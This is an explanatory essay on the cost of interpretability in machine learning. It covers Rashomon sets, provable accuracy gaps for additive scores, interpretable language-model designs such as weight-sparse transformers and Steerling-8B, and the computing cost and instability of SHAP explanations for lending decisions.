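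She goes too far when she writes that complex neural networks haven't made much progress on noisy problems "because they can't". A Rashomon set is defined relative to the best model in some class. If a hundred older methods all reach the same accuracy, the cause may be noise or a pattern that none of them can find, and the results look the same either way until a better method arrives. The recent gains of tabular foundation models suggest that some of what looked like noise was a pattern that older methods had missed.

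The set can also be large when the data have little noise. In 2024 Rudin and colleagues gave the example of a standard collection of handwritten digits, which is easy for almost any method because the digits look so different from one another. The set is tiny when a complicated rule produces the outcomes with no randomness. A black box is such a rule, so a readable surrogate that has to copy its outputs faces a trade-off between simplicity and faithfulness, even where a readable model of the noisy outcomes would not.

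### Objections to the Rashomon argument

Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, object that nobody has shown that Rashomon sets are usually large or that large ones usually contain simple models. They are right that this has not been shown across all fields of application, but the noise argument, published three months later, partly answers the objection for data about people. They also note that even a decision tree can grow too large to read.

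Their third objection is that a good readable model may exist without anyone being able to find it. No fast general method is known for finding the best possible tree, and Dziugaite and colleagues note that finding a short logical formula that fits the data can be infeasible even when finding a longer one is easy. Crook and colleagues therefore add development time to the trade-off. With a fixed amount of time, a team may have to give up some accuracy or some readability, but with more time it may improve both. This objection is now weaker for ordinary tables. Rudin and colleagues' tree for the FICO data, which has seven end points, took 8.1 seconds to find, and newer programs can list every good small tree for many datasets within minutes.

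Time matters more when the inputs must first be turned into useful features. Someone who knows lending can suggest a useful new column for a table, but nobody has managed to define by hand the pixel features that distinguish a wolf from a dog. Crook and colleagues take the long failure of hand-built features in image recognition as evidence that some patterns are too complicated for simple models.

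### A gap that more data cannot close

Sometimes a readable model provably must lose accuracy. Suppose a bank screens card payments with two yes/no questions, the four combinations of answers are equally common, and a payment is fraudulent exactly when the two answers differ.

| Customer lives in Britain | Payment comes from Britain | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes |
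| Yes | Yes | No |

An additive score has the form S = constant + f1(home) + f2(payment), and the bank flags a payment if S is above a cut-off t. Each value of f1 and f2 appears once on each side of the following equation, so it always holds:

S(no, no) + S(yes, yes) = S(no, yes) + S(yes, no)

If every case is classified correctly, both scores on the right must be above t, so their sum must be more than 2t. Both scores on the left must be at or below t, so their sum can be at most 2t. The two sums are equal, so this is impossible. An additive score can classify at most three of the four cases correctly, or 75%, for example by flagging every payment with at least one "yes". More data would not help, because the whole loss is approximation error.

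A two-level decision tree that splits on where the customer lives and then on where the payment comes from gets all four right. A GAM with an interaction term for these two features also works, and so does a one-item scorecard if an analyst thinks of adding a column for "same country". The 25-point loss is therefore specific to one form of interpretability and can be avoided by using another.

Software can still miss the good tree. Either question alone leaves half the payments on each side fraudulent, so neither offers any immediate benefit, which is the basis on which some programs pick each question. CART, the 1984 tree-building program that Breiman helped to create, works in roughly this way. Rudin argues that the B Breiman gave trees for accuracy reflected CART's performance rather than that of trees in general.

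Trees represent some simple rules poorly. If an outcome is positive when an odd number of ten yes/no inputs are "yes", a tree needs 1,024 end points to be always right. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (2024) gives a more general result about trees built from a fixed set of simple questions. For a broad family of such sets, if trees of some limited depth can match a target to a given level of accuracy, then a single fixed depth is enough for every level of accuracy. Other targets can be matched as closely as one likes, but only by trees whose depth has no such limit. This setting therefore lacks the smooth trade-off shown in DARPA's chart, though a tree of the fixed depth may still be too deep for a person to read.

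### The price of explainability in clustering

The loss from explainability is known exactly for clustering, a task related to prediction, but there is no general figure for the accuracy lost in prediction itself. Clustering sorts cases into groups when there is no outcome to predict. For example, a lender might want ten groups of similar customers. One method, k-medians, picks k centres to minimise the total distance from each customer to the nearest centre, where distance is the sum of the differences on each input. The boundaries between groups can depend on every input at once, so it may be hard to tell a customer why she is in a particular group.

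The readable version sorts customers with a decision tree that has k end points, and each question compares one input with a threshold. The explanation for group four might then be "income below £30,000 and card use above half the limit". In 2020 Dasgupta and colleagues asked how much worse the best such tree can be than the best unrestricted grouping. This ratio of total distances, in the worst case over all datasets, is the price of explainability. Gupta and colleagues proved in 2023 that for k-medians it is at most

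1 + H(k − 1), where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n

The bound is 2 for two groups, about 3.83 for ten and about 6.18 for a hundred. It can't be improved much when the number of groups, k, is large, because some datasets force a ratio of nearly the natural logarithm of k.

A lender with ten groups therefore knows, before seeing any data, that there is always a readable grouping with a total distance at most 3.83 times that of the best grouping. The ratio may be far lower for real customers. This limit can be proved because the theorem defines both "readable" and "loss", which discussions of the trade-off in prediction rarely do.

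### Fact or value judgement?

Philosophers disagree about whether the trade-off is a matter of fact or of moral choice. In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz describe a common view, which they associate with Justin Biddle and others, that designers can't avoid such trade-offs and must settle them with value judgements. For example, a less accurate diagnostic model may delay treatment, while an opaque one may prevent doctors from catching its mistakes, and calculation alone can't determine which is worse.

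Grote and Buchholz reply that a trade-off exists only if accuracy and explainability conflict and choosing between them is hard, and that one of these conditions often fails. The goals don't conflict if a readable model is as accurate as the black box, as often happens with tabular data. The choice is not hard if one goal clearly matters more. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its users want accurate predictions that they can check in the laboratory, so Grote and Buchholz hold that accuracy takes priority without any appeal to moral values.

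The reply resolves the conflict better than it resolves the hard choice. One can measure whether a readable model matches a black box on a given dataset. But accuracy comes first for AlphaFold only because of what its users want it for, and a lender has no such agreed purpose. If a lender's best GAM would cost £200,000 a year more in bad loans than its best black box, somebody must decide whether applicants' ability to check and contest refusals is worth that much.

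Grote and Buchholz also say that they know of no proof that the trade-off exists. The fraud example proves that it exists for additive scores, and the clustering theorem nearly settles the question for threshold trees. There is still no proof for interpretability in general, and there can hardly be one while the word has no fixed meaning. Choosing a meaning is partly a value judgement, because it depends on who has to understand the model.

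## What does interpretability cost in large language models?

A lender with a table of loan data can compare a scorecard with a black box and choose between them, but text generation offers no such choice because no model small enough to read by hand can write a usable paragraph. A large language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes each one using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A developer who wants to explain the output can train the model so that its internal workings are easier to follow, or analyse an ordinary model after training. Asking the model to write out its reasoning requires the fewest resources, but that text may not reflect how the model produced its output.

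### Training with almost every weight at zero

In an ordinary transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, each neuron connects to thousands of others and responds to many unrelated things. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small transformers trained at OpenAI to have very few connections. After every training step, the software keeps the largest weights in each part of the network and sets the rest to zero. It gradually keeps fewer weights over the first half of training, until about one in 1,000 is left in the sparsest models.

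The models learned from Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 small tasks. In each task, the model chooses between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close quoted text. For each task, a search removes as many parts of the network as it can while keeping the error below a fixed level, and the remaining parts are the circuit for that task. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary ("dense") model that predicted code equally well. Performance on a task collapsed when the researchers deleted only its circuit, which shows that the model uses those parts.

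The quotation-mark circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. One early signal marks where a quotation opened, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later component uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal forward, which determines the closing mark. A person can follow this process from start to finish.

Another circuit determines whether a list of lists needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, so the researchers expected that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. Very long lists did cause this mistake, including in dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the explanation is faithful, because the researchers used it to predict an error that the model's ordinary behaviour didn't reveal.

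The researchers worked through three circuits by hand, which took about one researcher-day per circuit, and they had picked ones that looked simple. They fully traced the circuit for quotation marks but described only part of the mechanism for a task about a variable's type. Before this analysis, the search for the smallest circuit took 256 runs for each combination of model and task.

The extra computing is a much bigger problem. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. The main reason, according to their appendix, is that graphics chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits built for this do about 989 trillion operations a second, and the rest of the chip does about 60 trillion. If the non-zero weights are scattered, the chip must either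 multiply blocks that are mostly zeros or use its slower circuits. Training also requires calculating an update for every weight, including those at zero, because any of them might become one of the largest after the next step.

Better software could recover some of the lost efficiency, but Gao and colleagues think sparse networks can never be as efficient as dense ones and are unlikely to reach the level of the leading models. At a fixed model size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve both, but the researchers found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

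Even in weight-sparse models, most weights remain unexplained. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) describes an automated method in which a language model writes a short account of when a single weight matters and then checks the account on new text. The accounts passed this check for 17–35% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models and 5–9% in two dense ones.

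### Steerling-8B and its concept layer

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models, reports a far lower cost. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe its Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion weights. In an ordinary transformer, a long calculation ends in a list of numbers called the hidden state, and a last layer converts this into a score for every possible next token. Steerling has an extra layer just before that last step, which rewrites the hidden state as a sum:

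hidden state = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

A known concept is something a reader could recognise in a text, such as Mediterranean cuisine or sarcasm, and the company's library has over 33,000 of them. There are about three times as many unknown concepts, which the model forms during training and which have no human labels. The last layer only takes weighted sums, so each token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from each concept and the remainder. This has the same form as a GAM. If the word "goal" gets a score of 7, sport might contribute 4 points, an unlabelled concept 2 and the remainder 1. The finished model uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts per prediction.

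An opaque transformer still calculates how strongly each concept is present in the text. The sum shows that sport added 4 points, but not why the model treated the text as being about sport. Madsen and colleagues say openly that they "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable".

The concept layer accounts for about 4% of Steerling's weights. The library stays the same size as the rest of the model grows, so this share falls from 89% in a model with 10 million weights to under 1% in the largest. A smaller model with 0.6 billion weights also had to label about 1.5 trillion tokens of training text. By the usual rule of two operations per weight per token, the labelling took about 2 × 10^21 operations, or 2–3% of the 7.6 × 10^22 used to train Steerling. This estimate excludes the work of creating the library.

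### How much ability did Steerling lose?

Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without the concept layer, varying the amount of computing by a factor of about a thousand. For each kind of model, they fitted a curve showing how loss, a measure of prediction error, falls as computing increases. They conclude that interpretability causes "a small, fixed" offset rather than a penalty that grows with size.

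The reported offset is in the curve's exponent, so calling it "fixed" is confusing, because the exponent controls how quickly the gap between two curves changes. The models with concepts improved faster with size. For models that write one token at a time, the exponent was −0.070 with concepts and −0.060 without. The researchers attribute this partly to the smallest models, where the concept library takes up most of the weights and lowers performance. Without that handicap, the improvement would look less steep. The results are decent evidence that the cost doesn't rise sharply with size, but weaker evidence about how large it is.

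A small difference in loss can also correspond to a large difference in computation. With an exponent of −0.060, doubling the computation lowers the loss by only about 4%. Madsen and colleagues used their small models to predict a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, about 4% below the actual 2.72. The prediction is accurate by the standards of the field but too rough to rule out that interpretability raises the loss as much as halving the computation would.

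The comparison with other companies' models is easier to understand, but the gap in scores has several causes. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests, about 11% lower in relative terms than the 57.8% average of six open models of similar size. Those six models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Steerling beat LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) but was far behind OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). None of these models is close to the best current models.

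The often-quoted "within 10%" figure applies only to this base version. Most people would use the version of Steerling trained further to follow instructions, which averaged 33.6% on six tests, about 26% lower than the 45.4% average for five similar models.

It isn't clear how much of either gap comes from interpretability. Steerling had less training, its data contained little mathematics or code, and a badly chosen training schedule hurt its general knowledge until a later stage of training repaired the damage. The fairest test would compare Steerling with an 8-billion-weight model that had the same data and training but no concept layer, but Madsen and colleagues compare it with other developers' models.

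### How interpretable is Steerling?

Guide Labs has a commercial interest in the answer and designed the four measures of interpretability itself. Training directly rewarded three of them, so good scores on those mostly show that training worked. The fourth measures how well the tokens that a concept makes more likely fit the concept's label. Another language model rated this fit at an average of 3.77 out of 5.

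The most important of the four is the share of each prediction that goes through concepts, which is 87.6% for the base model. This share includes both labelled and unlabelled concepts. If half of it came from unlabelled concepts, a person could name the concepts behind only 43.8% of the prediction.

The other 12.4% comes from the remainder, which nobody has interpreted. Madsen and colleagues tried removing it from a smaller model so that every prediction would go entirely through concepts, but the model's ability fell enough that they kept it. Steerling's small loss of ability therefore depends partly on keeping an uninterpreted component.

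A label can also be misleading. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. The arithmetic would still be exact, but a reader would draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) found a related problem in image classifiers with a concept layer, which often stayed accurate by relying on concepts that were not in the picture. Language models may have the same problem even if their concepts have sensible names.

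There is some better evidence that Steerling's concepts have the effects their labels describe. The researchers turned up one concept at a time and had a language model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2. With a concept turned up, the base model scored 1.25 for how strongly the concept appeared and 1.06 for writing quality. Asking for the concept in the prompt, which they tested on an earlier version, scored 0.91 and 1.59. Turning up a concept therefore changes the text as expected, but the writing is worse than when the prompt asks for the concept.

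### A middle option

Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, tried to make more of a model's interior readable than Steerling does, without the huge amount of compute that sparse weights need. They started from the idea that a hidden state of 2,048 numbers seems to carry far more than 2,048 distinct features, which overlap. If each layer could pass on only a short list of active features from a very large dictionary, a person could read the list. But storing such a dictionary at every layer takes too much memory.

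They solve this by calculating the dictionary instead of storing it. Every feature has a number, which the software writes in binary. Each position in the feature's pattern uses a fixed selection of the binary digits. The position is plus if those digits contain an even number of ones and minus if they contain an odd number. Feature 5 is 101 in binary, so a position that uses the first and third digits is plus, because they contain two ones. The selections come from the theory of error-correcting codes, which guarantees that any two patterns overlap very little.

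Mack and colleagues call the extra expense an "interpretability tax" and put it at 8 to 14 times the cost of training a dense model to the same ability. It has two parts:

| Model size | Training tokens needed | Time per token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 205 million weights | 9.4 times as many | 1.5 times as long | about 14 times |
| 1.3 billion weights | 6.7 times as many | 1.2 times as long | about 8 times |

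The paper presents the whole range as the cost at 1.3 billion weights, but multiplying its figures gives 14 only for the smaller model. The cost might therefore shrink as models grow, although two sizes are too few to tell.

Their features apply only to the blocks of neurons in each layer. The other half of the layer, the attention mechanism that moves information between tokens, stays as opaque as before. When the researchers added the same kind of bottleneck to the attention mechanism, the model predicted about as well but was harder to interpret.

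### Why the estimates are so far apart

The three projects seem to disagree about the cost of interpretability by a factor of hundreds, but they made different things readable:

| Method | Reported cost | Largest model | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse weights | 100–1,000 times the computing | Tens of millions of non-zero weights | The complete circuit for a simple task |
| Parity bottleneck | 8–14 times the training cost | 1.3 billion weights | The features entering one part of each layer |
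| Concept layer | 4% of the weights and a small change in the loss curve | 8 billion weights | The last step before each token |

The loss of accuracy or the extra resources needed rise steeply with the share of the calculation that has to be readable. Gao and colleagues want to follow a behaviour through individual weights, so they have to constrain every part of the network. Guide Labs leaves the transformer almost unchanged and makes only its output readable. The two results are compatible, and neither supports a general claim that interpretability in language models requires large or small sacrifices.

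The contrast between "small offset" and "1,000 times" also comes partly from the different units. OpenAI's figure is the extra computing needed to reach the same ability, while Guide Labs' main figure is a change in a loss curve. On a curve with an exponent of −0.060, wasting 99% of the computing raises the loss by only about a third.

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026; a different Gao), shows a similar pattern across many more designs. They rate the training cost, running cost and performance of about 30 methods. They report that models sending everything through labelled concepts often lose accuracy, and they rate models with an extra unlabelled channel as about equal to black boxes. This fits what happened when Guide Labs tried to remove Steerling's remainder.

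The survey's ratings are words such as "low" and "high", not measurements, and at least one is doubtful. It rates the computing needed to run sparse-weight models as "low", but the OpenAI team says these models need 100 to 1,000 times the computing both to train and to run. Models with so few nonzero weights would need little computing to run if chips could skip the zeros efficiently.

### Analysing an ordinary model afterwards

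Most developers will not accept even an eightfold increase in training costs, so they train an ordinary model and study it later. Like any post-hoc explanation, studying the model after training does not change its ability, and developers can choose how much of it to examine.

The main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Mack and colleagues cite as many as 34 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. If we assume, only for illustration, that the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, the autoencoder would need 34 million × 4,096 weights to detect the features and the same number to rebuild the hidden state. That is about 280 billion weights to read the model at a single point.

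Interpreting every layer of a model takes much more memory and computation than interpreting a few. When Mack and colleagues built ordinary dictionaries into each layer of their model with 1.3 billion weights, the total grew to 4.5 billion weights with smaller dictionaries and 14.2 billion with larger ones. Training ran at about a third of normal speed with the smaller dictionaries and ran out of memory with the larger ones. Because these dictionaries were part of the model during training, the slowdown doesn't apply directly to analyzing a model afterward, but an analyst who wants to cover every layer still needs dictionaries of a similar size. An analyst who studies only a few layers risks missing something in the others.

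The features may also reveal less about the model than they appear to. Mack and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Heap and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to untrained transformers with random weights. The features scored almost as well on automatic tests of interpretability as those from trained models. Madsen and colleagues add that two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points find different features. This resembles the Rashomon effect in loan models, except that here the different accounts describe the same model.

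Features built into the model avoid part of this problem, because the model's later calculations have to use them. In tests by Mack and colleagues on three known behaviours, changing the model's answer took fewer edits with the parity features than with features from a sparse autoencoder. But a language model was better at describing the autoencoder's features in words, so the features that are easiest to describe apparently don't always give the most control.

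Circuit tracing maps how features influence one another on the way to an output, and its main limit is labour. Gao and colleagues note that one earlier method produced circuits with thousands of parts and hundreds of thousands of connections, which nobody could check by hand. A newer method, from Ameisen and colleagues in 2025, gives clearer maps of commercial models, but an analyst has to make a separate map for each prompt, and the maps don't fully explain attention. Gao and colleagues spent a researcher-day on each circuit, and each circuit covered a task with two possible answers in a small model designed to be readable. At that rate, one person could cover about 220 such tasks in a working year, while a commercial model performs far more tasks in far messier ways.

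Gao and colleagues also suggest a way to combine the two approaches. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a translator between them at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change across, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type. A developer could do this for a narrow but important subject, such as deception, without having to explain everything the model does. So far they have demonstrated the method only on two simple tasks in a four-layer model.

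### Asking the model to explain itself

A language model can also write out its reasoning, which takes far fewer resources than any other kind of explanation. It needs only the computing for a few hundred extra tokens, with no new training or work by researchers, and anyone can read the result.

The problem is that a model's written explanation may not be faithful to its internal calculation. Madsen and colleagues argue that nothing in ordinary training makes the two match, and they cite five papers from 2023 to 2025 in support. A concept layer wouldn't solve this either. Steerling could give an exact account of why it wrote the words "card use", but that wouldn't explain why it recommended refusing a loan.

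Their argument is strongest when the model answers first and explains afterwards, since the explanation can't have influenced the answer. It is weaker when the model reasons first, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the written steps affect the answer. On a long calculation, the model may depend on them. A developer can check this by changing or deleting a step and seeing whether the answer changes. Even if it does, the text may leave out something else that mattered.

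A lender could run a similar check without looking inside the model. Suppose a language model recommends refusing an application and gives card use at 80% of the limit as the reason. The lender can resubmit the application twice, once with only the card use lowered and once with only the applicant's postcode changed. If a new postcode reverses the recommendation, the stated reason was incomplete at best. If lower card use makes no difference, the result is harder to interpret, because another problem might be enough for a refusal by itself.

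Each variation requires another run of the model, so checking ten facts takes about ten times as much computation as the original decision. That is still far less than tracing a circuit requires. But it tests only one explanation of one decision, so the next applicant's explanation would need its own check.

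## What does it cost to explain every decision?

A lender that decides a million applications a month can't check each explanation by hand, so it needs software that explains every decision automatically. The cost of computing is the easiest to calculate. The lender also needs staff to build and defend the explanations, which can change from one run to the next. Each explanation also reveals something about the model.

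### Shapley values

SHAP's feature attributions are Shapley values. For a model with n inputs, the score of input i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S of the other inputs, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of inputs in the group. The term v(S) is the model's average output when it has the applicant's real values only for the inputs in S. The software fills in the rest with other people's values, known as background data. (n! means 1 × 2 × ... × n.)

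If the model receives the applicant's details one at a time, the change in its output when card use is added can depend on the order. The formula defines the Shapley value of card use as the average of that change over all possible orders. The fraction in the formula is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Suppose a model predicts an applicant's risk of default from her card use and payment history. The predicted risk is 10% with neither input, 20% with card use alone, 14% with payment history alone and 40% with both. Card use adds 10 points if it comes first and 26 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 18. Payment history adds 4 or 20, so its value is 12. The two values add up to the full 30-point rise from 10% to 40%.

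Shapley values are hard to compute exactly because the number of groups of inputs doubles with each extra input. Four inputs form 16 groups, 20 form about a million and 35 form about 34 billion. A scorecard avoids this problem because its items never interact. If the average applicant earns 45 points for card use and a particular applicant earns 15, the difference is −30 whatever order the inputs are added in, so the Shapley value is −30.

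### Shortcuts and what they give up

Tree ensembles also have an exact shortcut. Suppose one end point of a tree adds 4 to the score, and an application reaches it only when it combines the applicant's card use with the background person's income. Card use then gets +2 and income gets −2, however many other inputs the model has. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, apply a formula of this kind to every end point and add up the results, so the software doesn't have to list the subsets.

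They tested it on 100 trees, with about 3 million cases to explain and 5 million rows of background data. By their estimate, the first efficient algorithm, from 2020, would have needed eight years. A 2023 method took 44 minutes, and theirs took 162 seconds on an ordinary processor or 16 seconds on a graphics chip.

The most popular variant for trees uses no background data. It estimates the effect of a missing input from how many training cases went down each branch. This is fast, but *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) notes that it can give different explanations for two equivalent trees. The variant that uses background data is more accurate but slower in the standard SHAP package, where running time grows with the number of applicants multiplied by the number of background rows. *WOODELF-HD* (2026) puts the running time for a large fraud dataset at several days, even with shallow trees. Nadel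 and Wettenstein add that the package uses only the first 100 background rows, so a lender that supplies 10,000 may be getting a cruder explanation than it thinks.

Neural networks have no such general shortcut. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) found that listing every subset took 9 seconds on a credit dataset with about a million subsets and ran out of memory on anything larger. The paper's method sorts the subsets into groups and calculates guaranteed upper and lower limits for each group, splitting a group only when its limits are too far apart. It found exact values for up to 25 inputs, typically taking 316 seconds for the largest case. At that speed, a million explanations would take one graphics chip ten years.

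Most people therefore estimate the scores from a sample of subsets. KernelSHAP, a widely used estimator, tries perhaps a thousand. One run is much faster than an exact calculation, but the only way to see its error is to repeat it. On one dataset, 100 repeats with large samples took Boetius and colleagues 346 seconds, while their exact method took 25 seconds.

### The computing bill for a million decisions

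Explaining a million decisions a month at 1,000 model calls each requires a billion calls a month. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained 9,000 credit decisions with up to 1,024 subsets each and 100 background rows per subset, or roughly 920 million model calls. This took one graphics chip about 24 hours. At that rate, a billion calls would take about 26 hours.

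But the lender would need more than 1,000 calls per explanation to get the same quality. Testing 1,000 subsets with 100 background rows each takes 100,000 calls. A month's decisions would then take about 111 days of computing, or four chips running continuously. Assuming a chip costs £1 an hour, that comes to about £2,700 a month, or a quarter of a penny per decision.

Computing time depends far more on the type of model than on the number of applicants. With the tree shortcut, a month's explanations might take a minute or two. If each call went to a large language model and took one second, even the smaller figure of a billion calls would take 32 years on one machine. A lender using such a model would have to explain only its refusals, make far fewer calls per explanation, or choose another kind of explanation.

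### Which models are easy to explain?

Computer scientists have also studied how efficiently software can answer different questions about a model. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compared decision trees, weighted sums and neural networks. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to ensembles. In the table, "easy" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Hard" means that no known method solves every case within such a limit.

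| Question about a decision | One tree | One weighted sum | Tree ensemble | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How few changes would reverse it? | Easy | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Do these particular facts settle it? | Easy | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that settles it? | Hard | Easy | Very hard | Very hard |
| How many ways of filling in the other facts lead to approval? | Easy | Hard | Hard | Hard |

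Neither trees nor weighted sums are easier on every question. For the question in the last row, there may be no quick way to count the combinations that pass a weighted sum's cut-off if the weights are arbitrary. The loan scorecard avoids this problem because its points are small whole numbers, so software can tally how many combinations reach each total.

Bassan and colleagues found that tree ensembles are hard to explain even when every tree is tiny. Ensembles of only a few trees are manageable, but two weighted sums voting together are already hard. The paper also lists Shapley values for tree ensembles as hard, which is consistent with the 162 seconds above because that calculation explained a different output. Nadel and Wettenstein explain a score that is the sum of the trees' outputs, so they can treat each tree separately. Bassan and colleagues explain the final yes or no, which depends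 on all the trees at once. A lender that uses the fast method therefore learns what raised the applicant's risk score, but not necessarily what turned an approval into a refusal.

These results describe the worst case, and real models can be much easier to explain. Boetius and colleagues took 34 seconds to compute exact values for a network that recognizes handwritten digits, although the image had 64 regions, which form more than 10^19 subsets. The results also do not measure whether people can understand the answer, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge.

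### Disagreement between methods

Two explanation methods can give different reasons for the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work, and 21 had run into this problem. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against the same refusal in another. In a separate online study with 24 data scientists, 86% of responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or showed no idea how to resolve the conflict.

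*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces many of these conflicts to assumptions that users rarely see. One such assumption is what it means for an input to be missing. Suppose a model uses income but ignores home value, and applicants with higher incomes own more expensive homes. If the software replaces missing values with those of random people, home value gets a score of zero. If it uses only people who resemble the applicant on the known inputs, home value can get a large score because it gives a clue to income. The two approaches are guaranteed to agree only when the inputs are unrelated to one another, which is rare in lending.

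Both scores are correct, but the first describes what the model uses and the second describes what its output is associated with. Neither is generally a causal effect, so a high score for card use doesn't mean that paying off the card would make the applicant less likely to default.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree more. This would save staff from choosing between conflicting charts. But agreement doesn't make the explanations faithful to the model, because two methods that share a mistaken assumption can agree on a wrong answer.

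### Different reasons from the same method

SHAP can also give different reasons for the same decision. Hwang and colleagues describe a loan applicant whom a neural network confidently refuses. In one run, the top three reasons are the credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another run with the same model and applicant, the software draws a different random sample, and the top three are savings, current-account status and credit history.

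That example was hand-picked, but Hwang and colleagues found that the top reasons changed substantially across several datasets and types of model, even when the model was confident. They cite an earlier study by Yuan and colleagues in which explanations became more stable as the background sample grew from 100 rows to 1,000. The larger sample requires about ten times as many model calls, which would raise the million-decision lender's bill from £2,700 to £27,000 a month.

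Remedies that need less computation can be misleading. Summarising the background data into a few typical cases made the results more repeatable, but those results could be far from the ones obtained with the full training data. Fixing the random seed also gives the lender the same list every time, but the list still depends on an arbitrary draw.

Some changes to the data leave the reasons for a decision largely intact. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced exact values of one input with ranges, such as age bands, and kept the prediction model fixed. The sizes of the attributions changed, but their order barely did. For LIME, rerunning the method changed the order more than switching to ranges did. Whether readers would notice or care about the changes in size is untested.

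Even a perfectly stable method can give different reasons for the same prediction when the model changes. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) reports 93,510 comparisons, across 24 datasets, between models that gave the same predictions. In 35.4% of them, the two models' rankings of the inputs had a correlation below 0.5. In one example, boosted trees and a logistic regression both rate a defendant as high-risk, but the main factor is prior convictions for the trees and age for the regression.

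The 35.4% figure may overstate the practical problem, because the correlation weights a swap of the two least important inputs the same as a swap of the top two. But the pattern still fits the Rashomon effect seen in the FICO loan models.

### Unstable attributions in credit scoring

Some lenders may want a model that gives more weight to large losses than small ones. Ordinary training counts a default on £1,000 and a default on £50,000 as equally serious, while cost-sensitive training weights each mistake by the money at stake. *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring* (Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit, 2025) tested how this weighting affects explanations on four public credit datasets, assuming that a default loses the lender 75% of the loan.

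The table shows average results for boosted trees. Expected cost uses the predicted probabilities and is compared with that of a model that gives everyone the average default rate. Savings use the actual decisions and are compared with approving everyone or refusing everyone, whichever is cheaper.

| | Ordinary | Cost-sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.837 | 0.803 |
| Reduction in expected cost | 28.8% | 55.4% |
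| Savings from decisions | 47.5% | 49.1% |

To measure stability, they retrained each model 25 times on different samples and each time explained its predictions for the same 300 applicants. They repeated this with the share of defaulters in the training data varying from 1% to 30%. For each input, they divided the standard deviation of its importance by its average importance. Scores of 19, 20 and 21 over three rounds would give 0.05, while scores of 10, 20 and 30 would give 0.5.

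SHAP scores varied more for the cost-sensitive models at every default rate on all four datasets (p < 0.001), and LIME showed a similar pattern. The instability was worst when defaults were rare, at 1% or 3% of the training data. Ballegeer and colleagues suggest that a few very expensive defaults can dominate training, so the model changes a lot depending on which of them are in the sample.

The model was retrained every time, so some of the changes in the explanations must reflect real changes in the model. The results therefore don't show that SHAP describes any one cost-sensitive model badly. The changing explanations are still a practical problem for a lender that refits its model regularly, since an applicant with the same finances might get a different main reason in April than in March.

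The financial benefit is also less clear than the expected-cost figures suggest, because the cost-sensitive trees were trained to reduce expected cost. Their advantage in savings is only 1.6 percentage points, and the differences in savings among the eight models tested were not statistically significant. On this evidence, a lender could give up stable explanations for very little financial gain.

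### Staff time and records

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* argues that a doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients. New doctors therefore have to explain their decisions to senior ones, while experienced doctors usually don't.

A doctor can also decide to explain a decision later, for example if a patient sues, but a model's owner has to plan ahead by storing the model's inputs and outputs. To reproduce a SHAP explanation two years later, the lender would also need the same model version, background data and settings. Storage is cheap, since 12 million decisions a year at 5 kilobytes each take up 60 gigabytes. Keeping old models working and protecting the personal data in the records take more effort.

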